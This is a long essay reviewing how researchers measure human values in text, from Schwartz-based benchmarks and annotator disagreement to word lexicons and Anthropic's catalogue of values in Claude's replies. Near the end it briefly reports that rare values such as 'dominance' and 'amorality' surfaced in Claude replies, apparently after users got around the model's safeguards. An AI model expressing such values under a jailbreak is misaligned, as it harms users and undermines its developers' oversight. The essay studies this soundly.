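Nineteen of the categories are Schwartz's own, and the twentieth is "universalism: objectivity". The other three inventories added many specific values but only one new category. This could mean Schwartz's list covers human values well, or that people who start from his categories fit almost any value into them.

Merging inventories also assumes that an item keeps its meaning when moved to another list. Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues (2025) tested a similar assumption in *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*. They wanted to convert a large Dutch panel's ratings of Rokeach's 36 values, collected since 2008, into scores for Schwartz's ten values. They matched items to Schwartz's values by definition, then mapped the correlations between items in ten subsamples to see whether each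 item fell where its definition put it.

Many items did not group with the values they were expected to measure. "Freedom" belongs to self-direction in Schwartz's survey, but it grouped with the universalism items in all ten subsamples. "True friendship" also grouped with universalism instead of benevolence. The team moved some items, dropped others, and ended with scores for eight values. They found no usable items for power or tradition, the two values Schwartz had said were missing from Rokeach's list.

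Smallenbroek and colleagues are generous in calling all eight scores reliable and valid. Internal consistency was 0.62 for benevolence, 0.57 for universalism, between 0.42 and 0.48 for achievement, conformity and stimulation, and only 0.18 for self-direction. Hedonism and security have one item each. The security item, "national security", did not appear in the security region in any of the ten subsamples, and the team advises against relying on it.

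The evidence is better for the scores as a set. Their arrangement closely matched the one from a standard Schwartz questionnaire in another Dutch sample. Universalism was associated with left-wing views and conformity with right-wing views, as the theory predicts.

The distortion is clearest in self-direction. The conversion reassigns "freedom" and drops "independent", so the self-direction score consists of "creative" and "wisdom". Self-direction ranks fifth among Dutch values on this score but second on the fuller Schwartz questionnaire, largely because the questionnaire includes an item about making one's own decisions and being free. Anyone comparing the two rankings might conclude that the Dutch care less about independence in one survey than in the other, when the converted score no longer measures independence.

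Translation between languages caused further losses. Rokeach's "family security" became simply "the family" in Dutch, and the team dropped it as ambiguous.

### Labelling an argument

Kiesel and colleagues used their scheme to label about 5,300 short arguments. For the 2023 ValueEval competition, the organizers expanded the collection to about 9,300 and invited teams to build systems that reproduce the labels.

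*EAVIT* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) states that an argument gets a 1 for each category it "resorts to" and a 0 for each category with which it has no clear connection. One argument in the collection calls for a ban on human cloning because a crowd of identical people acting the same would cause trouble. It has the label "security: societal" because its reason concerns disorder in society. An argument against cloning on religious grounds would belong under tradition.

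Competitions like this usually report F1, which combines two kinds of success. Precision ($P$) is the share of a system's labels that are correct, and recall ($R$) is the share of the correct labels that the system finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In an invented example, 30 texts express humility, and a system labels 40 texts as expressing it, 10 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.25 (10/40), its recall is 0.33 (10/30) and its F1 is 0.29. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the values, so a rare value counts as much as a common one.

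The best entry in 2023 reached an F1 of 0.56. Zhu and colleagues later raised this to 0.69 by combining two models. A small model, trained on the labelled arguments, first identifies the categories that clearly apply or clearly don't. GPT-4o then classifies the doubtful ones, about three per argument, using a prompt that defines only those categories. GPT-4o alone, with all twenty definitions in the prompt, scored 0.52.

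Kim and colleagues ran the winning 2023 classifier on conversations in which one person comforts another. Among people who started very distressed, those whose distress fell most expressed an average of 7.9 positive values in their last four turns, compared with 6.5 for the rest. The difference may be real, but it depends on a classifier that learned from arguments about public issues. Someone who feels better may also write more sentences of the kind the classifier labels.

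### Finding nineteen values in single sentences

The 2024 edition of ValueEval replaced arguments with sentences from news articles and political manifestos, and used Schwartz's nineteen values. Annotators also recorded whether the sentence described each value as attained (fulfilled) or constrained (frustrated). Most systems predict only whether the value is present.

This task is much harder than labelling arguments, because an argument gives a reason that usually points to a value, while about half of these sentences have no value label. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, compared several kinds of system on 14,569 test sentences, and the best reached a macro-F1 of 0.314. The table gives the best result from any of their systems for each of ten of the nineteen values.

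| Value | Test sentences with this label | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism: nature | 293 | 0.594 |
| Tradition | 196 | 0.458 |
| Security: societal | 1,151 | 0.450 |
| Conformity: rules | 911 | 0.447 |
| Achievement | 911 | 0.395 |
| Hedonism | 125 | 0.341 |
| Self-direction: action | 512 | 0.212 |
| Humility | 30 | 0.179 |
| Self-direction: thought | 171 | 0.156 |
| Conformity: interpersonal | 195 | 0.133 |

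Rarity explains only part of the difference. Tradition and interpersonal conformity have almost the same number of sentences, yet the best score for tradition is more than three times as high. Sentences about nature or tradition probably contain obvious keywords, such as "forest" or "church". Interpersonal conformity means taking care not to upset people, which political news seldom describes explicitly. A study that uses such a system to count values will therefore measure environmental concern fairly well and interpersonal conformity very poorly.

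Yeste and Rosso also tested whether the surrounding text helps models label a sentence. In the Lisbon passage, only the lines before "I think I'd be ashamed" connect the shame to the mother. They trained DeBERTa, a fairly small language model, on labelled sentences, and adding the rest of the document raised its macro-F1 from 0.260 to 0.285. The larger version of DeBERTa also improved with the full document, but got worse with only the two sentences on either side. Three general-purpose language models not trained on the task did slightly or clearly worse with the full document than with the sentence alone.

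Larger models didn't reliably score higher either. The larger DeBERTa was no better than the smaller one. The best untrained model scored 0.241, although the biggest of them has several hundred times as many parameters as the small DeBERTa. The comparison between DeBERTa and the untrained models mostly shows the benefit of training on examples from the same collection. The untrained models date from 2024 and 2025 and received no worked examples, so Yeste and Rosso treat their scores as a minimum. Current models may do considerably better.

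Explaining the categories improved scores most reliably. Yeste and Rosso wrote 58 short passages with definitions, labelling advice and contrasts between similar values. For each input, a program added the two passages closest to it in meaning. Scores rose for every model, by 0.013 to 0.030. To find out why, the researchers repeated the test with two random passages. The trained DeBERTa gained almost as much from these, so it seems to have benefited from repeated exposure to the definitions. Gemma, the smallest of the untrained models, gained reliably only when the passages were relevant to the sentence.

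The added passages could correct some labels and introduce errors in others, even within one article. In one sentence, a minister argued that the country needed immigration to maintain its living standards. Given the whole article and two passages on societal security, DeBERTa corrected its label from "benevolence: caring" to "security: societal". In another sentence, a commissioner admitted that officials had to handle irregular arrivals better. Annotators had labelled it only "conformity: rules", but the passages led the model to add "security: societal".

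The theory's hierarchy was less useful. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, trained a model to recognize broad groups of values, such as openness to change and conservation, and used it as a filter. If that model found no sign of conservation, the system deleted any label for tradition, conformity or security. The filter can remove false labels but can't restore missed ones, and when the model overlooks a group, the system deletes the correct labels in it too. Filtering never reliably beat direct prediction, and for several groups it did significantly worse. Setting a separate cut-off for each label and averaging several models helped more.

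The filter failed because the broad groups were hard to detect. The F1 for openness to change, for instance, was only 0.34. The result therefore doesn't count against Schwartz's circle. A system that used the groups as a hint rather than a filter might still benefit from them, but the researchers didn't test one.

### When readers disagree

All these scores measure how well a system matches its annotators, so relying on them assumes that the annotators' labels are right. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values?*, examined that assumption with posts from X. They collected posts from the feeds of 281 Americans, then recruited another 1,079 people to rate 30 posts each, from 0 to 6 on all nineteen values. This produced 32,370 annotations of 5,211 posts. Annotators first went through training, and those who failed a short test could not continue.

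Agreement was still low. The researchers ranked the nineteen values by each reader's ratings of a post, and the average correlation between different readers' rankings was 0.201. For example, readers of a post saying that not all disabilities are visible agreed that it strongly expressed concern for all people and did not express tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some took the post as a reminder to be humble when judging others.

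The correlation of 0.201 exaggerates the disagreement, as Epstein and colleagues acknowledge. It is not comparable with a kappa of 0.2. Suppose two readers each find a single value in a post, but not the same one. They agree that the other seventeen values are absent, yet their correlation is about −0.05. If both find no values at all, their perfect agreement is not counted. The rating procedure probably added to the exaggeration. Readers saw the narrow values only within broad groups they had already marked as present, so one early difference could produce several later ones.

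One explanation for the rest of the disagreement is that the categories are unclear. Humility was among the values with the largest disagreements and is also one of the hardest for the sentence classifiers. Its definition in the sentence benchmark, recognizing one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things, is open to interpretation in many ways. Gibbins and Walker had already found that people attach different meanings to Rokeach's value words. If this explanation is right, researchers should write better definitions, give more examples and merge categories that readers can't tell apart.

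Epstein and colleagues favour another explanation, that people see different values in the same post and no single answer is correct. In support, they found that for eight of the nineteen values, how strongly people held the value predicted whether they saw it in a post. Republicans were also more likely than other readers to see several values, including humility.

One research team built a system that predicts which values a particular reader will see in a post. Each reader answered 25 questions about posts that had divided people in an earlier study. A statistical model combined those answers with predictions from a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained on posts that people had largely agreed about.

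| Comparison with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without special training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| Average of the other readers | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on high-agreement posts | 0.294 |
| Personalized model | 0.334 |

The last step is evidence that some of the disagreement comes from stable differences between readers rather than carelessness, because nobody can predict random errors from 25 earlier answers. But about three quarters of the improvement over untrained GPT-4o came from learning what readers had in common, and the remaining quarter from modelling the individual. A system that predicts the average also has an advantage over any single person, because averaging cancels out errors and people therefore agree better with an average than with one another.

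The personalized model's results also fit both explanations. A reader who always understands "humility" as modesty in judging others will give predictable ratings, and so will a reader who understands it as knowing one's place, but they will still disagree because the word is unclear. Researchers could separate the explanations by asking readers to define each value before rating the posts. If people who share a definition still see different values in the same post, the difference lies in how they perceive the post.

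For now, whether to label values as each reader sees them or by one set of rules depends on the purpose. A social media feed that promotes posts expressing a user's values needs labels that match what that user sees in the posts. A historian comparing newspapers needs the same rules for everyone, even if some readers would object to the results.

### Language models as annotators

Using a single language model to label texts makes the labels more uniform, but they then depend on which model the researcher picks. For *Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026), people from 14 language groups read summaries of 14 novels and wrote down the lesson of each story, producing 588 morals. Wu and Piper then had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash label each moral with any of Schwartz's ten values that applied, using the same definitions.

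GPT-4o assigned none of the ten values to 35.9% of the human morals, compared with 4.8% for Gemini. Gemini assigned security to 65.1% of the morals and tradition to 11.1%, while GPT-4o assigned security to 17.3% and tradition to 1.2%.

Wu and Piper had no human labels to compare these with, so the figures can't show which model was closer to human judgment. Individual cases suggest that Gemini assigned values too freely. Gemini, but not GPT-4o, assigned tradition to the moral "Internal conflict and division can lead to a civilization's ultimate downfall", which doesn't mention customs or religion.

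The two models agreed on 85.3% of all yes-or-no decisions, but random labelling at the rates they used for the human morals would produce about 73% agreement.

The models did largely agree on which values were more common, and both found Schwartz's values more often in morals written by language models than in those written by people. Wu and Piper therefore use the labels only for such comparisons. Absolute percentages, including estimates of coverage, are much less reliable. Schwartz's ten values cover 64% of the human morals by GPT-4o's labels and 95% by Gemini's. The true figure matters because some of the lessons people wrote, such as "Fate always finds you", don't obviously belong to any of the ten, and an annotator that always assigns a category will hide such gaps in the taxonomy.

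Using several models together doesn't fully solve the problem. Wang and colleagues applied Kiesel's scheme to 2,865 news articles. Several language models proposed values for each person or organization in each passage, and the team kept the labels on which the models strongly agreed. Models checked the other labels again, and people reviewed only those still in doubt. This produced 168,061 labels, an average of 3.7 for each actor in each passage, compared with 0.58 per sentence in ValueEval.

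Some of that gap is expected, because many of the passages are longer than a sentence and the full scheme has 54 values. But if all the models assign values too readily, they will agree on the extra labels, and no human will review them. The simplest safeguard is to have people label a random sample that includes cases on which the models were confident.

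## Values found in people's own essays and Facebook posts

A researcher who labels texts using only Schwartz's ten values can't discover others. For *Values in Words* (2015), Boyd, Wilson and colleagues asked people to write about their values and derived categories from the responses. They then tested whether these categories or Schwartz's questionnaire were more strongly related to everyday behaviour.

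Between May and July 2014, 767 people completed three tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. They wrote for at least six minutes about the central values in their lives, and for at least another six about everything they had done in the past week. They also filled in the Schwartz Value Survey, rating how important each of 57 items was as a guiding principle. The researchers subtracted each person's average rating from their scores, so a positive score means a value matters more to that person than their average item does.

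### The meaning extraction method

The team used the meaning extraction method to find categories in the essays. This method treats words like questionnaire items and identifies groups of words that the same people tend to use. Chung and Pennebaker (2008) introduced it in *Revealing Dimensions of Thinking in Open-Ended Self-Descriptions*, a study of 1,165 texts in which students described themselves.

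1. A program reduces words to their basic form, so that "drove" and "driving" both become "drive".
2. It removes function words, such as "the", "of" and "she", along with words that few writers used. In a tutorial on pet adoption ads, Markowitz (2021), in *The Meaning Extraction Method*, kept only words that appeared in at least 10% of the ads.
3. It builds a table with a row for each text and a column for each remaining word. A cell contains 1 if the text includes the word and 0 if it doesn't, however often the word occurs.
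4. Principal component analysis, a form of factor analysis, finds groups of columns that tend to have their 1s in the same rows.
5. A procedure called varimax rotation makes the groups more distinct.
6. The researcher decides how many groups to keep, reads the main words in each and gives it a name.

Step 4 depends on the correlations between words. Suppose that 20 of 100 essays contain "god", 10 contain "church" and 8 contain both. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, only about 2 essays would contain both. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the share of essays containing each word and $p_{12}$ for the share containing both, the correlation is

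$$r = \frac{p_{12} - p_1 p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}} = \frac{0.08 - 0.02}{0.12} = 0.5$$

Each word then gets a loading on each theme, which is roughly its correlation with the theme as a whole. Varimax looks for the rotation that maximizes

$$V = \sum_{q}\sum_{j}\left(\ell_{jq}^2 - \overline{\ell_q^2}\right)^2$$

where $\ell_{jq}$ is the loading of word $j$ on theme $q$ and the bar marks the average squared loading for that theme. $V$ is high when a few words load strongly on a theme and the rest hardly at all, which makes the theme easier to name.

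This procedure doesn't consider what the words mean. In Chung and Pennebaker's data, "shy", "outgoing", "reserved" and "loud" all fell on the same side of one factor, because people who describe how sociable they are use words from both ends of the scale. A high score on that factor shows that the writer discussed sociability, but not whether they were sociable.

Boyd and colleagues found 16 themes in the values essays. The table shows nine of them.

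| Value theme | Some of its words |
|---|---|
| Work | hard, work, best, job |
| Honesty | truth, honest, lie |
| Faith (positive) | church, God, Bible |
| Growth | live, life, learn |
| Social | friend, love, life |
| Family growth | child, raise, family |
| Indulgence | spend, money, enjoy |
| Empathy | kind, respect, treat |
| Principles | central, guide, principle |

The essays about the past week produced 27 behaviour themes, including chores, errands, pet care, gaming, yard work, family care and keeping in touch with friends. One theme combines "bank" and "coffee" with "MTurk", the site where participants earned money by writing the essays. This theme would probably not appear in a sample recruited elsewhere.

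The "principles" theme probably comes from the instructions, which asked participants to write about the "central" values that "guide" their lives and about their "guiding principles". The "decision making" theme, with "make", "difficult" and "decision", also repeats wording from the instructions. LIWC's *Meaning Extraction*, a guide published by the makers of the text-analysis software, recommends removing words that are common only because of the setting, such as "dream" in dream reports. In the essay study, neither theme correlated noticeably with any survey value or behaviour.

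### Weak agreement with the survey

To score an essay, the researchers calculated the percentage of its words that belonged to each theme. A 100-word essay with four empathy words scored 4% for empathy. The categories come from the data, but the scoring is ordinary dictionary counting and has the same risk of false hits.

The correlations with the survey mostly made sense. People who used more faith words scored higher on tradition and lower on self-direction, and people who used more honesty words scored higher on benevolence. But the correlations were weak. Boyd and colleagues marked each pair of theme and survey value with an R² of at least .01, which means a correlation of at least 0.1 in either direction, and only about 30 of the 160 pairs reached that level. Half of the themes, including work, had no marked link to any of Schwartz's values.

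Wilson (2019), in *Natural Language Processing for Personal Values and Human Activities*, tried to predict the survey scores directly from the same participants' writing. For each value, he divided people into five equal groups by score and trained models to predict each person's group, which random guessing would get right 20% of the time. For tradition, which the models predicted most reliably, the best accuracy was 29% in cross-validation and 38% on a final test set of fewer than 80 people. For some other values, the models did no better than chance. So the poor agreement isn't just caused by how Boyd's team grouped the words.

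This could mean the survey misses values people care about, or that a few minutes of writing is a poor measure of their values. Boyd and colleagues favour the first reading and illustrate it with someone they call Participant Z.

In an 84-word essay, Z writes about trying to behave morally towards everyone, enjoying talking to people who are in the mood for it, working hard to earn money honestly, and trying to stay positive. Z's highest survey scores were 0.88 for self-direction and 0.61 for hedonism, the lowest was −1.72 for power, and the rest were close to zero. The essay scored 5.95% on the growth theme (sample average 2.48%) and 4.76% on the work theme (sample average 1.10%). Boyd and colleagues conclude that the survey offers little insight into Z's values, while the themes give strong indications of them.

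The survey is more informative than that, because a score of −1.72 means that Z rated power far below most other items, which fits an essay that never mentions status or control. The theme scores are less informative than they look. Each word in an 84-word essay counts for 1.19%, so Z's growth score amounts to five words, and the essay contains "life" three times and "live" twice. The work score amounts to four words, which match "work", "hard" and two uses of "best". But Z used "best" to write about keeping a positive attitude and hoping for the best, so half of the work score has nothing to do with work. "Life" also belongs to the social theme, and its three uses are enough to produce Z's entire social score of 3.57%.

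Someone reading the essay would still learn things the ten survey scores don't show, such as Z's wish to earn money honestly, so the example supports reading what people write more than it supports counting their words.

### Fourteen behaviours against six

The main argument for the value themes is that they were more closely related to behaviour than the survey values were. Of the 27 behaviour themes, 14 correlated with at least one value theme, while only 6 correlated with at least one survey value. Two behaviour themes, relaxation and meetings, correlated only with survey values.

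The themes had more chances to correlate with behaviours than the survey values did, because 16 themes and 27 behaviours make 432 pairs, while ten survey values make 270. But chance explains few of the links. With 767 people, a correlation of 0.1 has a p-value of about 0.006, so chance alone would produce two or three links for the themes and one or two for the survey. The published table marks about 25 links for the themes and about 15 for the survey.

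By those totals, a single theme was no more likely than a single survey value to correlate with a given behaviour, at just under 6% in both cases. The themes correlated with more behaviours partly because there were more themes and partly because their correlations were less concentrated on the same behaviours. Varimax favours themes that overlap little, whereas neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle tend to rise together, so several of them will often correlate with the same behaviour. Boyd and colleagues report only correlations between individual themes or values and individual behaviours. A fairer test would use all ten survey values together to predict each behaviour, do the same with all 16 themes, and compare the results on people the models weren't fitted to.

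A more serious problem is that the researchers used text to predict text by the same writer. Someone with children is likely to mention them in both essays, however much they value family. Some words also count towards both scores. For example, "money" and "spend" belong to both the indulgence theme and a behaviour theme about finances, so someone who often writes about money will score higher on both. The survey didn't have this advantage because its scores came from ratings.

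Boyd and colleagues make a similar complaint about earlier research, which often compared the Schwartz survey with other questionnaires and so compared one part of people's self-image with another. They could have avoided the problem themselves, because all participants had also answered a closed questionnaire about their recent behaviour, and those answers agreed very strongly with the essays about the past week. The researchers mention this questionnaire in a footnote but do not report whether the value themes predicted its answers better than the Schwartz survey did. Such a result would make the case for the themes much stronger, because the survey would have the advantage of sharing the questionnaire's format.

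The links are also weak. A theme that barely passes the threshold explains 1% of the differences between people, so it is almost useless for predicting what any one person did last week, though it may still be informative about people on average.

Researchers who use this method also have to choose the number of themes, and they usually pick one that gives themes they can interpret. Boyd and colleagues write that a different number would not change their conclusions, but they don't show the alternatives. Other work suggests that such choices can matter. Markowitz extracted five themes from ads for unadopted pets in two ways. Both produced themes about health, the adoption process and upkeep, but the other two themes differed. In Wilson's experiments with newsgroup posts, scientific abstracts and fiction, the way he prepared the texts sometimes affected the results more than the choice between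 the meaning extraction method and a standard topic model. LIWC's guide says there are no firm rules and suggests experimenting to find the most intuitive output. That is reasonable advice for exploring texts, but when researchers choose settings because they produce sensible themes, those themes are weak evidence of validity.

Boyd and colleagues caution that Participant Z's results don't show that the survey is inherently inferior, and that any values questionnaire would probably show similar discrepancies. In their abstract, they go further and describe self-report questionnaires as inadequate for capturing something as complex as values.

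### The same word lists on Facebook

In the second half of the study, the researchers took the value words from the essays and counted them in the status updates of 130,828 Facebook users, each of whom had written at least 200 words. Of these users, 1,260 had also taken the Schwartz survey. The researchers ran the meaning extraction method again, this time on the updates, to find out what people were doing and thinking about. The new themes included homework and exams, sports, religion, swearing, the online game Farmville and severe weather.

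Agreement with the survey was even weaker in the Facebook posts than in the essays, and only about 14 of the 160 pairs passed the same threshold. Boyd and colleagues expected this because people don't usually list their values on Facebook. The value themes again correlated with many more of the other themes than the survey did, and the researchers call this a conceptual replication.

The Facebook study has the same main weakness. Its value words and behaviour words came from the same posts, whereas in the first study they at least came from separate essays. The researchers removed words that appeared in both sets, so no word was counted twice, but closely related words remained. For example, "God" is in the value theme for faith, while "Jesus" and "pray" are in the Facebook theme for religion, so a correlation between those themes mainly shows that people who write about God also write about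 Jesus.

Some of the Facebook themes are not behaviours in the ordinary sense. One is severe weather, which happens to people, and another consists of words such as "sky", "dream" and "soul". A better test would compare the value words with records of behaviour made independently of the posts, such as donations, purchases or attendance at religious services.

Values are also harder to distinguish from topics in Facebook posts than in the essays. The essay instructions asked people for their values, so someone who mentioned work was probably saying that it mattered to them. People writing status updates get no such instructions, so they may mention work without valuing it. "Hard day at work" still scores 50% on the work theme, because two of its four words belong to the theme. The themes can show what occupies people, but a researcher needs further evidence to say that people value it.

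### A value lexicon built from many people's answers

Three years later, in *Building and Validating Hierarchical Lexicons with a Case Study on Personal Values* (2018), Wilson, Shen and Mihalcea used data from a wider range of people and more human judgement. They collected value words through text-message surveys in Kenya, the Philippines, and Trinidad and Tobago, and short online surveys in the United States and India. They added frequent words and phrases from values essays written in the last two countries, and a list of 50 values by the philanthropist John Templeton. After removing duplicates, they had 376 words and phrases.

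A program arranged these items in a tree by clustering their embeddings. Crowd workers then each saw a small part of the tree and dragged the items in it into groups that made sense to them. At least five workers sorted each part, and if there was no majority for one arrangement, the researchers asked up to five more. On average, 53% of workers chose the winning arrangement. In one tie, three workers grouped "girlfriend" and "wife" with "daughter", while three others put the romantic partners together and left "daughter" separate. Neither arrangement is wrong, but they lead to different categories. The researchers also replaced many of the workers' category names and moved some branches by hand.

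They then used embeddings to add similar words to each category. A word that was a candidate for two unrelated categories could go only to the closer one. Researchers can use the finished tree to count words for a narrow category, such as family, or for the broader category that contains it, relationships.

As a first check, Wilson and colleagues applied the lexicon to Reddit. Religion words made up 6.3% of the text in a forum about Christianity, and wealth words made up 5.3% in a forum about money. These results show that the lexicon recognizes topics, but a forum where people complain about churches could also score high for religion.

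Two other tests used human judges. In the first, judges saw five words from a category and one intruder, and picked two words that might not belong. Their picks included the intruder 81% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing. In the second, judges saw a category name and two Reddit texts, and chose the text that better expressed the category. One text had a high score for the category, and the other had either a low or a middling score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

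| Category | Found the intruder | Chose the high-scoring text over a low one | Chose the high-scoring text over a middling one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Siblings | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Career | 90% | 100% | 96% |
| Wealth | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Honesty | 94% | 67% | 78% |
| Work ethic | 86% | 45% | 50% |
| Justice | 82% | 43% | 39% |
| Helping others | 86% | 36% | 31% |
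| Respect | 36% | 11% | 48% |

The categories that did best in the second test are mostly subjects people talk about, such as siblings and money. Several categories that sound more like values did no better than guessing, or worse. Judges easily recognized that the words for justice and helping others belonged together, but they didn't see texts full of those words as expressing justice or helpfulness. Like any word count, the lists probably miss some expressions of a value and count some words that don't express it.

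Wilson and colleagues call work ethic and order unreliable and suggest removing them. Justice and helping others did worse than work ethic in both comparisons, so they should be considered doubtful too. Each figure in the second test comes from only five pairs of texts, with ten judges per pair, so one badly chosen pair can shift a result considerably. Still, anyone using the lexicon to measure concern for justice should first read a sample of the texts that score highly.

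### Later tests

Boyd and colleagues had hoped others would use their approach across languages, places and periods. Wilson, Mihalcea and colleagues (2016) extended it to a comparison between cultures in *Disentangling Topic Models*, and a chapter of Wilson's thesis covers the same topic with American and Indian writers. Wilson reports that the conclusions differed dramatically between the two countries. The links between value themes and behaviours in a mostly American sample are therefore a poor guide to what researchers will find elsewhere with the same method.

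In *From Affect to Values*, Chen and Ye (2025) returned to a theory-based word list, translating the Personal Values Dictionary into Chinese. Native speakers rated how well each word fitted its value, and scores from texts by 230 people correlated with the writers' own value ratings. Chen and Ye then studied posts by 14,020 social media users during the COVID-19 pandemic and found that people who expressed more positive emotion tended to prioritize openness to change and self-transcendence. Both the emotion scores and the value scores came from posts, so this result shares the weakness of the Facebook study. However, Chen and Ye had also used questionnaires to examine the relationship among the first 230 people, so it is possible to check whether a pattern appears only in text.

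For *Collective self-understanding* (2022), Cork, Everson and colleagues analyzed about 1.8 million comments from 15 Reddit communities, including teachers, libertarians, Muslims and fathers. To keep topics out of the measurement, they used only features of style, such as pronouns and adverbs, and discarded categories about subjects such as family or power. They trained classifiers to tell each pair of communities apart, then drew a map with communities closer together if the classifiers often confused them. A community's position on the map was strongly related to its values, which the researchers took from existing data.

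With only 15 communities, a few unusual ones could produce much of that relationship. But Cork and colleagues had evidence for the values from outside the comments, which the Facebook study lacked. They can use pronouns and adverbs to show that two communities are similar, but those words don't name the values the communities share. To identify them, a researcher still needs a list of values or has to read what the members wrote.

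## Anthropic's catalogue of values in Claude conversations

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a language model to catalogue the values in replies written by Claude, the company's AI assistant. A language model can process far more text than a research team, and it can generate its own labels for values instead of choosing them from a list. The catalogue has 3,307 entries, from "helpfulness" to "filial piety". Each entry describes a pattern in the replies, and the researchers make no claim about what goes on inside Claude.

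### From conversations to categories

The team started with a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, 91% of which were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated how much subjective judgment each conversation required on a four-level scale. "What's the capital of France?" is purely objective, "Debug this function" is mostly objective, "Plan a 2-week Italy itinerary" is mostly subjective, and "Should I become a vegetarian?" is purely subjective. The team kept the two subjective levels, which left 308,210 conversations, or 44% of the sample.

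This filter affects which values can be found later. It keeps a lot of technical work, because a question about how best to scale a database counts as subjective when the answer depends on the circumstances. It removes a question about the symptoms of diabetes as mostly objective, even though a reply that urges the user to see a doctor shows concern for their safety.

Next, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each remaining conversation and listed the values in the assistant's messages. The researchers told it to look for four things:

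- places where the assistant endorses the user's values and helps the user achieve them
- values the assistant promotes through its own choices and framing
- considerations it adds that the user hadn't mentioned
- requests it redirects, and the values implied by doing so

Claude had to write two or three sentences of reasoning and then give each value in one to four words, or answer "none". The prompt did not define a value or include a list to choose from.

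A separate prompt covered the users' values. To protect privacy, it was stricter and allowed only values that users stated directly. For example, a user choosing between a resort and a cheap campground for a family reunion might say that the reunion should strengthen family bonds. Claude should list family bonds, but it shouldn't infer a concern for relatives with less money.

Privacy rules also limited what the catalogue could contain. Nobody on the team read the conversations. The system removed any value that occurred in only one or a few of them, however clearly it was expressed, and checked the remaining labels for private information.

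To sort the labels, a program computed an embedding for each one and applied k-means clustering. This method starts with a chosen number of provisional centres, puts each label with its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its labels, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. This reduces the total squared distance between the labels and their centres:

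$$\sum_{i} \lVert x_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of label $i$ and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the centre of its group.

For each k-means group, the program proposed broader categories based on the labels inside the group and just outside it. Claude 3.5 Haiku removed duplicate proposals, and the program assigned each label to the category that fitted it best. It then renamed the categories to match their final contents and repeated the process for the next level. Finally, the researchers reviewed every category and rewrote unclear, wordy or inaccurate names and descriptions. They had asked for four levels with five groups at the top, which largely determined the number of groups at the levels in between. The final hierarchy had 266, 26 and 5 groups above the 3,307 values.

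### What the definition lets in

For Huang and colleagues, a value is any "normative consideration" that seems to shape how an AI system answers a subjective question. A normative consideration is about what is good or right rather than what is true. This definition is much wider than Schwartz's because it includes even a standard for a single reply.

Two examples in the paper's appendix show the effect. Both come from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and the researchers ran them through the same prompts. In one, a user wants proof that Islam forbids currency trading. The assistant describes both sides of the scholarly debate and recommends asking a scholar, and it does the same when the user insists. Claude's labels are "epistemic humility", "religious respect", "neutrality" and "deference to expertise". "Epistemic humility" has no good place in Schwartz's list, because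 humility there concerns one's own importance, not the limits of one's knowledge.

In the other conversation, a user asks for shorter titles for products such as a fake pudding cake, and the assistant writes them. Claude's labels are "helpfulness", "efficiency", "clarity" and "practical competence". The researchers also had a stricter prompt, which covers only values the assistant states outright and excludes the politeness and professionalism that people expect of any assistant. With that prompt, Claude answered "none" for the same conversation.

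Across the whole sample, the stricter prompt produced a very different list, with ethical values and values about knowledge much more prominent, including "intellectual honesty" (2.6%), "harm prevention" (0.9%) and "epistemic humility" (0.8%). Huang and colleagues considered leaving ordinary helpfulness out of the main catalogue, but kept it because service values are a substantial part of what Claude expresses. That is a sensible choice for describing an assistant's behaviour, but it makes the catalogue less useful for finding out which values influence the assistant's advice.

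The definition also includes values in text that users request. If someone asks for a prayer, "religious devotion" counts because it guides the wording. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't mean Claude holds the value, and that the distinction is especially hard to draw for material such as marketing copy. Their prompt for identifying users' values excludes text that people share for editing but didn't write, while the main prompt for Claude's values has no comparable rule.

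### The most common values and the long tail

| Top group | Share of value mentions | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Getting things done well, quality, use of resources |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | Acquiring, organizing and checking knowledge |
| Social | 21.4% | Relationships, community, respect |
| Protective | 13.9% | Safety, security, ethical treatment |
| Personal | 11.1% | Growth, self-expression, psychological wellbeing |

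These percentages are shares of all value mentions, which is why they add up to 100%. A caption in *Values in the wild*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, mislabels them as shares of conversations. The figures for individual values in the next table, however, are shares of conversations.

| Value | In Claude's replies | Stated by users |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 23.4% | Not in top ten |
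| Professionalism | 22.9% | 1.5% |
| Transparency | 17.4% | Not in top ten |
| Clarity | 16.6% | 2.2% |
| Thoroughness | 14.3% | 1.5% |
| Efficiency | 6.6% | 2.6% |
| Authenticity | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Directness | Not in top ten | 1.5% |

Claude's five most common values make up nearly 24% of all mentions. The least common 75% of values each occur less than 0.04% of the time. If this percentage is a share of conversations, as in the table, each of these roughly 2,480 values appeared in fewer than about 125 conversations. Together they can account for at most a quarter of all mentions, about as much as the top five.

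The rare values include "architectural clarity", "national security" and "filial piety". They also include a few that Anthropic had tried to train out of Claude, such as "dominance" and "amorality". Most of these occurred in about 0.01% of cases. Anthropic thinks users had most likely found ways around the model's safeguards, and the researchers passed the cases on to safety teams. The researchers would have missed these cases if they had counted only the values they hoped to see.

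Huang and colleagues conclude that users express more diverse values than Claude does. Some of the contrast comes from the counting rules. The extractor counted Claude's values even when they were only implied, but counted users' values only when they were explicit. It found an average of 4.0 values per conversation for Claude, with none in 1.4% of conversations, and an average of 1.48 for users.

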